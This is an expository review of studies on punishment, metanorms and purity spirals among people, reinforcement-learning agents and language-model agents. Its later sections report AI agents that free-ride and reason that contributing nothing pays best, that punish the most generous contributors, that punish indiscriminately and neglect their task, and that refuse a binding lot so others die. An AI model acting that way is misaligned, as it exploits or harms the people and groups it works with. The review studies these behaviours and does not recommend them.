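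On average, participants punished more when the earlier group had punished more. Among those who consistently followed the group, average punishment rose from 0.8 points when the group had spent nothing on punishment to 6.5 when it had spent the maximum. In the other half of the experiment, many people punished defectors more heavily if most of the earlier group had cooperated. This supports Henrich and Boyd's assumption that people tend to copy common ways of punishing.

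Li and colleagues then simulated populations in which some agents always punished defectors, some punished only if most others cooperated or punished, and the rest never punished. When mistakes are very rare, cooperation prevails in the long run if the share of agents that always punish, plus half the share that punish conditionally, exceeds one half. For example, if 30 percent always punish, more than 40 percent must be conditional punishers.

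An observer cannot easily tell sincere punishment from false enforcement, so both should encourage conditional punishers to punish. But participants in this experiment could punish only defectors, and most people object to defection, so the experiment does not show how many would help enforce a norm they disliked.

### Punishment as a signal of loyalty

The journalist Gavin Haynes popularised the term "purity spiral", also called moral outbidding, in a 2020 BBC radio documentary about online communities of knitters and readers of young-adult fiction. The encyclopaedia article *Purity spiral* describes it as a "hypothesized form of groupthink" in which members compete to show ever more extreme commitment to a value and punish doubt or moderation. The value supposedly must have no upper limit and no agreed interpretation, so that someone can always claim to be more committed than the rest.

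In the proposed feedback loop, members punish offenders to show their loyalty. As more members do so, punishing becomes a weaker sign of loyalty. Those who still want to stand out then have to apply a stricter standard, which turns some formerly acceptable members into offenders.

There is good evidence that punishing can signal trustworthiness. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person. A new partner then decided how much money to entrust to them. Partners sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 8 percentage points more of what they received than non-punishers did.

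In Jordan and colleagues' model, punishing is an accurate signal of trustworthiness because trustworthy people more often lose little by punishing, for instance because they have more allies to protect them from retaliation. Punishing stops being informative if everyone does it. Suppose half the members of a group are loyal, and 40 percent of the loyal members punish offenders but only 10 percent of the disloyal ones do. A member who punishes is then loyal with a probability of 80 percent. If pressure from others raises the two figures to 95 and 90 percent, that probability drops to 51 percent, so punishing barely improves a member's reputation. Refusing still harms it, because a member who does not punish is now loyal with a probability of only 33 percent, compared with 40 percent before.

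People also relied less on punishment when they could better signal their character by sharing money themselves. The proportion who punished fell from 41 to 30 percent, and punishers earned only 4 percentage points more trust than non-punishers and were no more trustworthy. A group that gives its members other ways to prove their loyalty may therefore be less prone to competitive punishment. However, Jordan and colleagues did not study escalation, and their participants could not invent a stricter standard.

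### A simulation in which the standard rises

*Runaway signals* (Lie-Panis and Dessalles, 2023) presents a model that does include stricter standards. Its agents differ in how committed they are to their group, and each can make a demanding display of commitment, such as keeping a fast, which is less demanding for the more committed. When others notice an agent's display, the agent attracts followers, each worth s. When agents have no other options, only the more committed make the display.

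Lie-Panis and Dessalles then let agents that make the display give up some payoff to express outrage at one that does not. Expressing outrage raises the chance that others notice the outraged agent's own display from p₁ to p₂, and the target loses h. The least committed agents now have a reason to make the display, because it keeps them from becoming targets. In one numerical illustration, some agents still did not make the display when h was a hundredth of s, but all of them did when h was a tenth of s.

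Once everyone makes the display, it no longer shows who is committed. Agents keep it up because the first to stop would be an obvious target. They also keep expressing outrage, now at agents whose display they happen not to have seen, because this makes their own more visible and so protects them. Expressing outrage is worth its cost c₂ if

c₂ < (p₂ − p₁)h / (1 − p₂).

For example, if outrage raises visibility from 50 to 75 percent, it is worthwhile as long as it is less of a burden than being a target.

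The most committed agents now have no way to stand out, so they adopt a more demanding display and direct their outrage at those who still use the old one. In a simulation with four evenly spaced levels of display, agents moved up step by step to the highest level if followers were valuable enough and outrage harmful enough. If every step adds the same burden, the escalation could in theory go on forever. Lie-Panis and Dessalles expect it to stop in reality because each further step would burden people more than the last.

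This is very close to the full ratchet, but it is a proof of concept. The simulation fixes the four levels in advance, so agents do not invent new offences. An agent that skips the display cannot express outrage, which excludes hypocrites. Agents face no penalty for failing to express outrage, so there is no metanorm. Adding one might speed up escalation, since members who would have ignored a small deviation would then have to punish it. Lie-Panis and Dessalles also say that the model does not yet explain why many displays stay stable at a moderate level or become less extreme again.

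Standards can tighten for reasons other than loyalty. Westermann and Coscia (2022), in *A potential mechanism for low tolerance feedback loops in social media flagging*, simulated a platform where users report news items for fact-checking and tend to pick those from the other political side. A side that is quick to report draws others towards it, so each side becomes less tolerant to keep up with its rival. Tolerance settles at a low level above zero. According to Coscia's *Social Media’s Intolerance Death Spiral*, a side that reports almost everyone gives nobody a reason to move towards it.

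The evidence that real groups go through purity spirals is still historical and anecdotal. Writers often cite the French Revolution, the Moscow Trials and the Chinese Cultural Revolution. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan describe how students in Beijing responded to Mao's warnings about hidden "revisionists" by accusing officials and then one another, which made everyone more suspicious. Such cases fit the feedback loop, but they also involved power struggles and rulers who encouraged the accusations. People remember these cases because they escalated, so to find out how often competition over loyalty leads to a spiral, researchers would also need to count the groups in which it faded out.

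### Conventions among language models

Populations of language models can settle on an arbitrary rule without anyone enforcing it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), a program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five rounds. The prompt told them to maximise their own points but did not tell them that they belonged to a larger population.

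Each population reliably agreed on one name, which varied between runs. Some names came up far more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no such preference. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. It can arise because early choices shape what agents remember, which then affects what they choose next.

Anagnou and Salge describe a follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026) that tested four language models on eleven pairs of competing words. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' individual preference for a word, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues simulated the largest populations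 with simple agents that chose words using probabilities taken from the language models. Testing agents singly or in small groups may therefore be a poor way to predict which convention a large population will adopt.

Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, which always used a different name, could tip a whole population into adopting it. The other agents don't oppose the new name and switch to match their partners. The true believers in Centola and colleagues' simulation are also a committed minority, but the majority there opposes the norm and gives in to pressure.

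The naming game therefore shows conformity without punishment of non-punishers. An agent cannot even choose to punish a partner who uses the wrong name, because both automatically lose 50 points.

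## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn whom to sanction

An agent in Axelrod's model recognises every defection it sees, and its punishments never miss. Agents trained by reinforcement learning may have to learn both to recognise defections and to punish them. In some experiments, they start with only a pixel view of their surroundings and a few basic actions, such as stepping forward or turning. They must learn by trial and error how to catch another agent, which agents to catch, and which of their own actions lead others to pursue them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) that researchers should study how agents carry out a choice as well as what they choose.

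Agents must then learn to punish a forbidden act reliably before others can learn to avoid it. A punisher in Axelrod's model gains a little by lowering a rival's score, but a reinforcement-learning agent maximises its own reward, so it gains nothing from the target's loss. The punisher still gives up some of its own payoff, which now includes any reward it could have collected in the time it spent chasing the target.

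### Silly rules as information

Many human rules have no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They illustrate this with the arrows of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and use only dark feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used only nine of them. The one man who made longer arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village.

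Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members learn whether their group still enforces its rules. Belonging to a group is worthwhile only if enough members enforce the important rules, and a member finds out whether they do by watching how bystanders respond to violations. Silly rules give members more chances to watch, with less at stake.

In the simulation, each of 100 agents is permanently a punisher or a non-punisher. The program pairs agents at random, making one the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 point otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Agents may leave the group and score zero, so staying is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers,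 ignoring any other losses.

Suppose 60 percent of a group's members are punishers and an agent estimates this correctly. If the estimate rests on the equivalent of 50 observations, meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 59 percent. If it rests on the equivalent of two, the estimate falls to 40 percent, and the agent may leave a group that is worth staying in. When nine out of ten interactions concern silly rules, the agent sees ten bystanders for every important interaction, so it can correct a bad first impression with little loss.

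Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated such a loss of confidence in 1,000 groups for each setting. When nine in ten interactions were silly and the cost of enforcement was low, about 75 percent of groups survived for 250 important interactions per agent, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the share of punishers actually fell to 40 percent, members of groups with many silly rules noticed sooner and benefited from leaving.

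This works only if silly rules use up few points. Punishers in the model give up a small amount before each interaction to signal that they will punish. With 60 percent punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.1 points on average to an agent, since the agent is the victim half the time. If each signal takes 0.02 points, ten signals use up 0.2 points, and groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly at 0.02 points per signal. When members were already confident about enforcement, silly rules only did harm.

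The argument depends on punishers enforcing every rule. If some members enforce rules about feathers but ignore theft, watching them do so reveals little about what happens to thieves. The model also fixes who punishes, so it does not explain why anyone would punish at a loss to themselves.

### Poisonous and harmless berries

Köster and colleagues gave silly rules a different function, as practice for agents learning how to punish. They first described their experiment in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Each population had 12 agents. In each episode of 1,000 steps, eight of them searched a small grid for berries, which grew back so quickly that the agents hardly competed for them. The berries came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, it earned 1 point instead of 4 for each further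 berry.

Agents find this hard to learn on their own because, by the time the poison takes effect, they have usually eaten berries of many other colours. They also discount future reward by 1 percent per step, so a loss 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value.

In two of the three conditions, eating a forbidden berry marked the agent with a colour that only other agents could see. Any agent could fire a punishing beam at any other, and a hit removed the mark.

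| Event | Acting agent | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | – | +4 |
| Eats a berry after the poison takes effect | +1 | – | +1 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The first condition had no forbidden berries. In the second, only the poisonous berry was forbidden. The third also had a silly rule that forbade one harmless berry.

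Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules. When there were rules, agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. Agents with the silly rule ate more forbidden berries at first, since twice as many kinds were forbidden, and were punished more. Later they ate fewer than agents with a single rule, and they consistently spent less time poisoned. Some populations with a single rule relapsed into punishing indiscriminately, but none with the silly rule did.

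The silly rule raised total reward only temporarily. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations that had both the silly rule and the important one with 15 that had only the important one. Populations with both rules earned significantly more in the third and fourth periods (t = 3.94 and 3.26). They also earned more in one later period, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. By the end of training there was no overall benefit, perhaps because of the extra punishment or because agents avoided poison partly by moving more slowly.

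The proposed explanation is that learning to enforce one rule helps agents enforce another, but learning to comply with one rule doesn't help them comply with another. Chasing a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, but avoiding pink berries does not teach an agent to avoid green ones. The silly rule therefore gives agents more practice at punishing. Reliable punishment then makes the poisonous berry easier to identify, because a loss of 35 points soon after eating it is a much clearer signal than a weaker appetite 100 steps later.

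A later manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), tested this in more detail. Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned afterwards. The correlation was −0.79 with the important rule alone and −0.50 with both rules, though the latter fell just short of statistical significance. Köster and colleagues also switched off learning and placed single agents in a room with only one berry or one marked agent. Agents from populations with the silly rule had learned to punish the marked agent and to avoid the poison sooner.

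The correlations alone could arise because some populations learn everything faster. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence because the experimenters chose which populations had the extra rule. The extra rule's benefit tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison worked, but it didn't increase steadily. Among the group sizes tested, the benefit was largest for groups of eight, the standard size.

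### What the payment for punishing assumes

A correct punishment earned the punisher 15 points, nearly as much as four berries, or as much as 15 berries if the punisher was poisoned. An agent that left punishment to others therefore missed a reward instead of avoiding a loss. The first hit also removed the mark, so agents had a reason to punish before anyone else did. This design removed the second-order free-rider problem by assumption, so nobody needed to punish non-punishers.

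Köster and colleagues say the payment can represent either an external reward or an inner satisfaction from punishing. Their example is medieval Iceland, where public meetings declared offenders outlaws and anyone could then take an outlaw's property. Such rewards exist, but the experiment starts with them in place. They can also have side effects, as the bounties in Sobkowicz's simulation did.

The environment also defined what counted as a violation and marked every offender correctly. An agent had to learn what the mark meant for its reward, but it could not be wrong about who had broken the rule, and the group could not change the rule.

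### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the fixed rule. In their Classifier Norm Model, agents infer what the group disapproves of from a public record of who punished whom. The model works as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another with a beam, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Everyone can read the record.
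2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and predicts whether members of the group would fire.
3. An agent that fires receives an internal reward if its classifier predicted disapproval, and an internal penalty if it did not. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the reward. Holding fire brings neither.
4. The agent learns to maximise the sum of these internal rewards and its ordinary reward from the game.

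An agent loses no points for firing, but it uses up its move and must wait briefly before firing again. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. The designers again supply the motive for punishing, through an internal reward that usually makes it worthwhile to punish when the group would. Agents don't risk punishment for holding fire. An agent's colour shows what work it has recently done, not whether it has punished anyone, so the classifier could hardly learn to disapprove of non-punishers.

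In one of the two test games, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so agents also have an incentive to leave it to others.

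### How a small bias becomes a norm

At first, agents fire roughly at random or to drive rivals away from food. Suppose the record contains 500 chances to hit agents that last planted red and 500 to hit agents that last planted blue. By luck, agents took 5 percent of the chances to hit red planters and 4 percent of the chances to hit blue ones.

| | Red planters | Blue planters |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 25 | 20 |
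| Not hit | 475 | 480 |
| Share of all hits | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Share of all non-hits | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Predicted disapproval | 53% | 47% |

Hits are rare, so training gives them the same total weight as non-hits. The classifier then predicts disapproval for any behaviour that is punished more than average. Here the predicted probability of disapproval is just above 50 percent for red planters and just below it for blue planters, so agents receive a reward for hitting red planters and a penalty for hitting blue ones. The initial gap of one percentage point widens in the next record, the classifiers become more confident, and agents learn to plant blue to avoid the beam.

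Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and the groups earned more than groups of ordinary learning agents. The higher-earning groups did not punish any less, so the gain came from a change in whom they punished.

Groups do not always settle on the best norm. Some settled on blue and then punished agents for planting any other colour. By a rough calculation that assumes agents share the berries equally, an all-blue field is worth more than twice as much to the group as an even mix of colours, because it produces three times as many berries. But it is worth a third less than an all-red or all-green field. Switching from blue to red would help half the agents and hurt none once the field had changed, but any agent that tries to start the switch risks punishment.

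The classifiers also had to stop learning at some point. In a second game, where agents must agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers learn throughout. Group reward rose sharply and then fell. The researchers suggest that the classifiers lost the ability to recognise free riding once it had become rare, or began to classify cooperators that were still receiving stray hits as offenders. The second explanation fits the arithmetic above. Once nearly everyone cooperates, the cooperators that happen to receive slightly more hits than average become the new offenders.

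When agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, groups still did better than ordinary learners, though not as well as with a complete public record.

### When nobody pays the punisher

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compares punishment that loses the punisher points with punishment that gains it points. Five agents played repeated two-player games in which each player scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, agents could punish their own partner, a member of another pair, or both, depending on the version. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. An agent that punished a defector then got some points back.

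When agents got 7 points back for punishing a defector, they lost 3 points overall. No population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection. When agents got 12 points back, they gained 2 points overall, and every version ended with high cooperation. The paper's main results all use the 12-point arrangement.

The failure is striking because punishing defectors could also earn agents a good reputation. Punishing a defector raised an agent's public score by 2, punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3, and in some versions agents chose their partners by these scores. Reputation was enough to sustain punishment in Hilbe and Traulsen's model, but there other agents knew from it exactly what an agent would punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi's score mixed punishment with cooperation, and it was not an input to the network that controlled punishment. A better score could also help an agent only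 when agents next chose partners, up to ten rounds later. The result therefore shows that these agents did not learn to punish to gain a reputation, but it does not rule out that other learning agents could.

When punishing was rewarded, agents that could punish only their own partners at first punished many cooperators, then learned to punish only defectors, though about 10 percent of actions were still defections. Agents that punished members of other pairs reached higher cooperation but never quite stopped punishing cooperators, and their groups received less reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation rose so quickly in these groups that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. This supports the idea that agents need practice at enforcement, although the experiment had no silly rules.

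They also criticise Yaman and colleagues' study of the division of labour for assuming that a metanorm makes agents punish according to a central table of sanctions, without modelling how the metanorm works. This assumption, like rewarding punishers, means that agents no longer have to solve the second-order problem.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) rejects payments for punishing as unrealistic. In its method, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most. An action counts as a defection if the network rates it as more likely than chance. A formula then sets the fine in proportion to the rating and lowers the probability of punishing if earlier punishments have not reduced defection. Both the punisher and the target lose reward, and in the main experiments they lose the same amount.

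The method did well in four games. In one, two agents collect coins, and an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 point while the other loses 2. The pair earned about 24.6 points with the trained network and almost nothing with an untrained one. Ordinary learning agents that could choose to punish mostly failed to learn to punish well. Even agents with a separate punishment network, trained to maximise the whole group's reward, kept taking each other's coins.

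However, the agents in Tang and colleagues' method do not decide for themselves whether punishing is worth the cost. In their proof for the public goods game, five agents each have one token, and contributions are multiplied by three and shared equally, so contributing costs an agent a net 0.4 tokens. If each of the other four fines a defector δ, an agent does better by contributing when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. The cost of punishing cancels out because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. The proof shows that agents will contribute if everyone follows the punishment formula, but an agent could avoid the cost of punishing by switching off its own formula and becoming a second-order free rider.

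Each agent also defines defection by how much an action hurts it relative to the other available actions, not by what the group has agreed to forbid. The worst available action therefore draws the full fine, even if it does little harm. In a hunting game with two especially harmful options, an agent that hunted a hare instead of helping to catch a stag received 36 percent of the full fine. Without those options, the same act could draw the full fine.

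Tang and colleagues also tested a method they call CNM, in which agents earn internal rewards for punishing in line with the group. In the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action and collected no coins. Tang and colleagues cite Yaman's study for this method, so it may differ from the one that Vinitsky and colleagues built. Still, the result shows that an internal reward for punishing can lead agents to neglect the task that punishment was supposed to protect.

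These studies therefore make very different assumptions about what punishing costs:

| Study | What punishing costs | Why agents punish |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A small signalling cost | The program makes some agents permanent punishers |
| Köster and colleagues | 20 points and some time | They get 35 points for hitting a marked agent |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | One move and a short wait | They get an internal reward for agreeing with the group |
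| Dasgupta and Musolesi, first version | 10 points, with 7 back for hitting a defector | They do not learn to punish |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, second version | 10 points, with 12 back for hitting a defector | They make a profit of 2 points |
| Tang and colleagues | As much as the target loses | A formula decides for them |

Agents learned to punish reliably only when doing so increased their own reward, and otherwise punished only if the designers had fixed the decision in advance. None of these experiments gave agents a reason to punish by letting others punish them if they didn't.

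### Practice or conformity?

Silly rules were useful practice in Köster and colleagues' experiment only when agents had to learn enforcement from nothing, violations of the important rule alone gave them too little experience, and each punishment earned a reward. Once agents had learned to enforce the important rule, the silly one mostly lost the group points, because each correct punishment still took away 20 points, the value of five healthy berries.

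The experiment also did not compare the silly rule with other ways to practice. Designers of artificial agents could stage extra violations of the important rule during training, or drop the silly rule once agents punish accurately. If either worked as well, the benefit would come from the number of practice targets rather than from having a pointless rule. Human societies cannot easily stage such practice, so silly rules may be more useful to them.

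The agents that obeyed the silly rule were not conforming in the usual sense, because they did not copy one another or try to fit in. The only difference they experienced between the harmless forbidden berry and the poisonous one was the poison. Conformity better describes the Classifier Norm Model, whose agents earn a reward for agreeing with the group. Rewarding agreement can do harm, since these agents sometimes enforced planting blue, which was worse than planting red for half of them and better for none.

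Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, treat this arbitrariness as a normal feature of norms, which they define by a group's conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. They add that the same process can stabilise bad behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson had shown in general. Similarly, if chasing a marked agent is a skill that transfers to any rule, agents trained on harmless rules will also be better at enforcing harmful ones.

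Artificial agents that join human groups must also decide how to treat silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that treats all enforced rules as equally important will make poor compromises when it cannot obey them all. But ignoring silly rules could also do harm. If many self-driving cars ignored the minor customs of the road, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the rules that prevent accidents.

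## Language-model agents that punish, and that punish non-punishers

Reinforcement-learning agents have mostly learned to punish only when punishing raised their own reward. Language models have learned from human writing, which contains many examples of punishment, so agents that run on them may punish as soon as a prompt explains how. Many do, though they often punish little and sometimes punish the members who contribute most. There is much less evidence that they punish non-punishers without being told to. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, reported that a metanorm had emerged among GPT-4 agents, but in the runs they describe, agents punished those who had punished cheating.

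### Paying to punish

In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, agents that joined the sanctioning group could reward one another as well as punish. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, so the group's total stayed the same. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so the group lost four in total. The researchers tested four conventional models and several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They compared the results with those of people who had played a similar game in a study by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006).

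| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
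| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. Groups of Llama agents contributed as much as people did while punishing about once for every 17 rewards. The possibility of punishment may still have influenced them, because every agent knew that the others could use it. Rewards also don't remove the second-order problem, because a member who leaves the rewarding to others keeps its tokens and still benefits if the rewards keep contributions high.

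The paper's title says that reasoning models become free riders, which fits o1-mini best. Its agents chose the sanctioning group only 28 percent of the time, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. One explained that without any mechanism to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would earn it the most. Agents run by o1-preview and by o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperating and defecting, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each, against five for the other models. At the low and medium settings, o3-mini agents rarely free-rode and tended to contribute about half their tokens whatever the others did. All five reasoning set-ups used early OpenAI models, so I would read the result as a finding about those models more than about reasoning in general.

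Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort agents' explanations for their choices. Groups whose cooperation grew offered cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than groups whose cooperation declined, and the declining groups appealed more often to the game's Nash equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. A model's explanation may not be the cause of its behaviour. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini mostly persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story.

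This design gives agents almost no way to enforce a metanorm. Each round has a single sanctioning stage, and the program shuffles the agents' labels afterwards, so an agent that noticed another sparing a free rider could not identify the non-punisher in the next round.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) also found large differences between models in a donor game where agents could give resources to one another and successful agents passed their strategies to later generations. Adding costly punishment raised the scores of agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not those of agents run by Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

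### Cooperation that depends on enforcement

The clearest case of punishment sustaining contributions comes from a model trained for teamwork. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations of up to nine copies of itself, rewarding each copy for the organisation's total result. They tested versions of the model saved during training in games that were not part of that training.

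In a public goods game without punishment, contributions averaged about half the endowment at step 50 of training, 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150 and 50 to 53 percent at the end. With a punishment stage, they stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. Every version of the model began the game generously, and the differences appeared in later rounds. Without punishment, nobody contributed in the last round in 23 percent of runs at step 100 and in 71 percent from step 150 onwards.

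Training on a shared reward therefore did not make the agents cooperate unconditionally. Someone who tested the model only with punishment would have seen the same high contributions at every step and missed the collapse at step 150.

These figures measure contributions, and the threat of punishment may have raised contributions without much actual punishing. Fehr and Gächter's students likewise contributed more as soon as punishment became possible. When contributions are this close to the maximum, there are few free riders to punish, so the agents rarely face the second-order problem.

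Another of Zarov and colleagues' scenarios shows what can happen when nobody enforces a rule. Eight agents play a crew that is running out of air, and two of them must leave for the rest to survive. Crews often drew lots, but the draw was not binding. At the last step of training, 68 percent of the agents chosen by lot complied. In two of the 30 runs at that step, most of those chosen refused, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven agents still aboard.

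### Punishing the contributors

Punishment had almost the opposite effect on a family of smaller models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters the game that Herrmann and colleagues had used in 16 cities. The last column below shows how punishment changed with the target's contribution, with positive numbers meaning that agents punished high contributors more.

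| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered those of every model. Agents run by three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, which made contributing even less attractive. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors.

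The comparison with people makes the models look worse than they are, because punishment had less room to raise the models' contributions. Without punishment, people's contributions fell to 3 tokens, while the Qwen agents' contributions mostly held steady or rose. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 15.6 tokens without punishment, slightly more than people reached with it.

Teo argues that these agents settle on a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and then keep to it. For example, when the prompt announced the last round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. Punishment can do little to change the behavior of agents that don't adjust to what happens to them, whether they are punished for defecting or for not punishing others.

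The results also shift with the wording of the prompt. The table comes from a version that called the sanction a "deduction". Teo then tried three other labels on four of the models without changing the costs:

| Model size (billions) | No punishment | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
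| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Changing the label shifted the 14-billion model's final contribution by up to 4.8 tokens, more than twice the 2.2-token drop seen with the "deduction" version. The 7-billion model contributed slightly more with a "fee" than with no punishment. Whom the models punished also changed considerably with the wording. Teo treats the punishment of high contributors as a secondary observation that needs replication.

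Teo's explanation is that agents single out the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, starting in the first round. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, which punished high contributors especially strongly in round one, but not the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors in round one and high contributors over the game as a whole.

Teo also found almost no link between receiving punishment in one round and punishing others in the next, and concludes that the agents did not retaliate. But the punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists only the current round's contributions. If the agents saw nothing else, they had no reminder that anyone had punished them, so the lack of retaliation may be due more to the prompt than to the models. A program also extracted the number of punishment points from each written answer and recorded a zero when it failed, so agents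 may have punished more than the totals show.

### Voting on a rule for a shared lake

In the experiments described so far, the prompt specified exactly how contributions turned into earnings. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. In their simulation, ten villagers fish in a lake that holds at most 300 fish. Each villager chooses how much effort to put into fishing, needs a fixed amount of fish to survive, and can deduct points from another villager who violates the community's standards. The villagers also propose and vote on a shared policy, written in ordinary language. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, when a villager starves, or after 50 rounds.

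Gupta and colleagues first tested this set-up with simple rule-based agents. When they switched off punishment at round 15, cooperation faded and the fish ran out sooner. However, under their listed parameters, an agent loses nothing by punishing, so there is no second-order free-rider problem to solve.

Punishment stayed on in all the language-model runs, which varied whether villages had a vote, a chance to learn from more successful villagers, both, or neither. Each version was run with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Villages with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds on average, those with only social learning 17.6, and those with neither 16.2. The average across all versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for villages with both. An explicit shared rule seems to have helped more than copying successful neighbours, who may have been successful because they overfished. The benefit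 varied by model. With only the vote, GPT-4o villages lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3.

Villages of DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, survived longest when fish grew back quickly, often reaching the 50-round limit, which is another reason not to generalise from o1-mini to other reasoning models. The policies DeepSeek-R1 villagers adopted also moved towards enforcement. An example from round 50 calls for a strict range of effort "with penalties", while the GPT-4o villagers' policy from that round only encourages restraint. Neither policy mentions villagers who fail to punish.

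### Seven GPT-4 agents in Axelrod's game

Horiguchi and colleagues tested metanorms more directly by adding conversation to Axelrod's norms game. Each of seven agents either takes a test honestly, which yields about 50 points, or cheats, which adds about 30 more. After the scores reveal who cheated, the agents speak in turn, and a speaker can give up 20 points to take 90 from any agent it names. The gain from cheating and the two losses from punishment are ten times Axelrod's values. Unlike in Axelrod's game, cheating does not lower the other agents' scores and is always detected.

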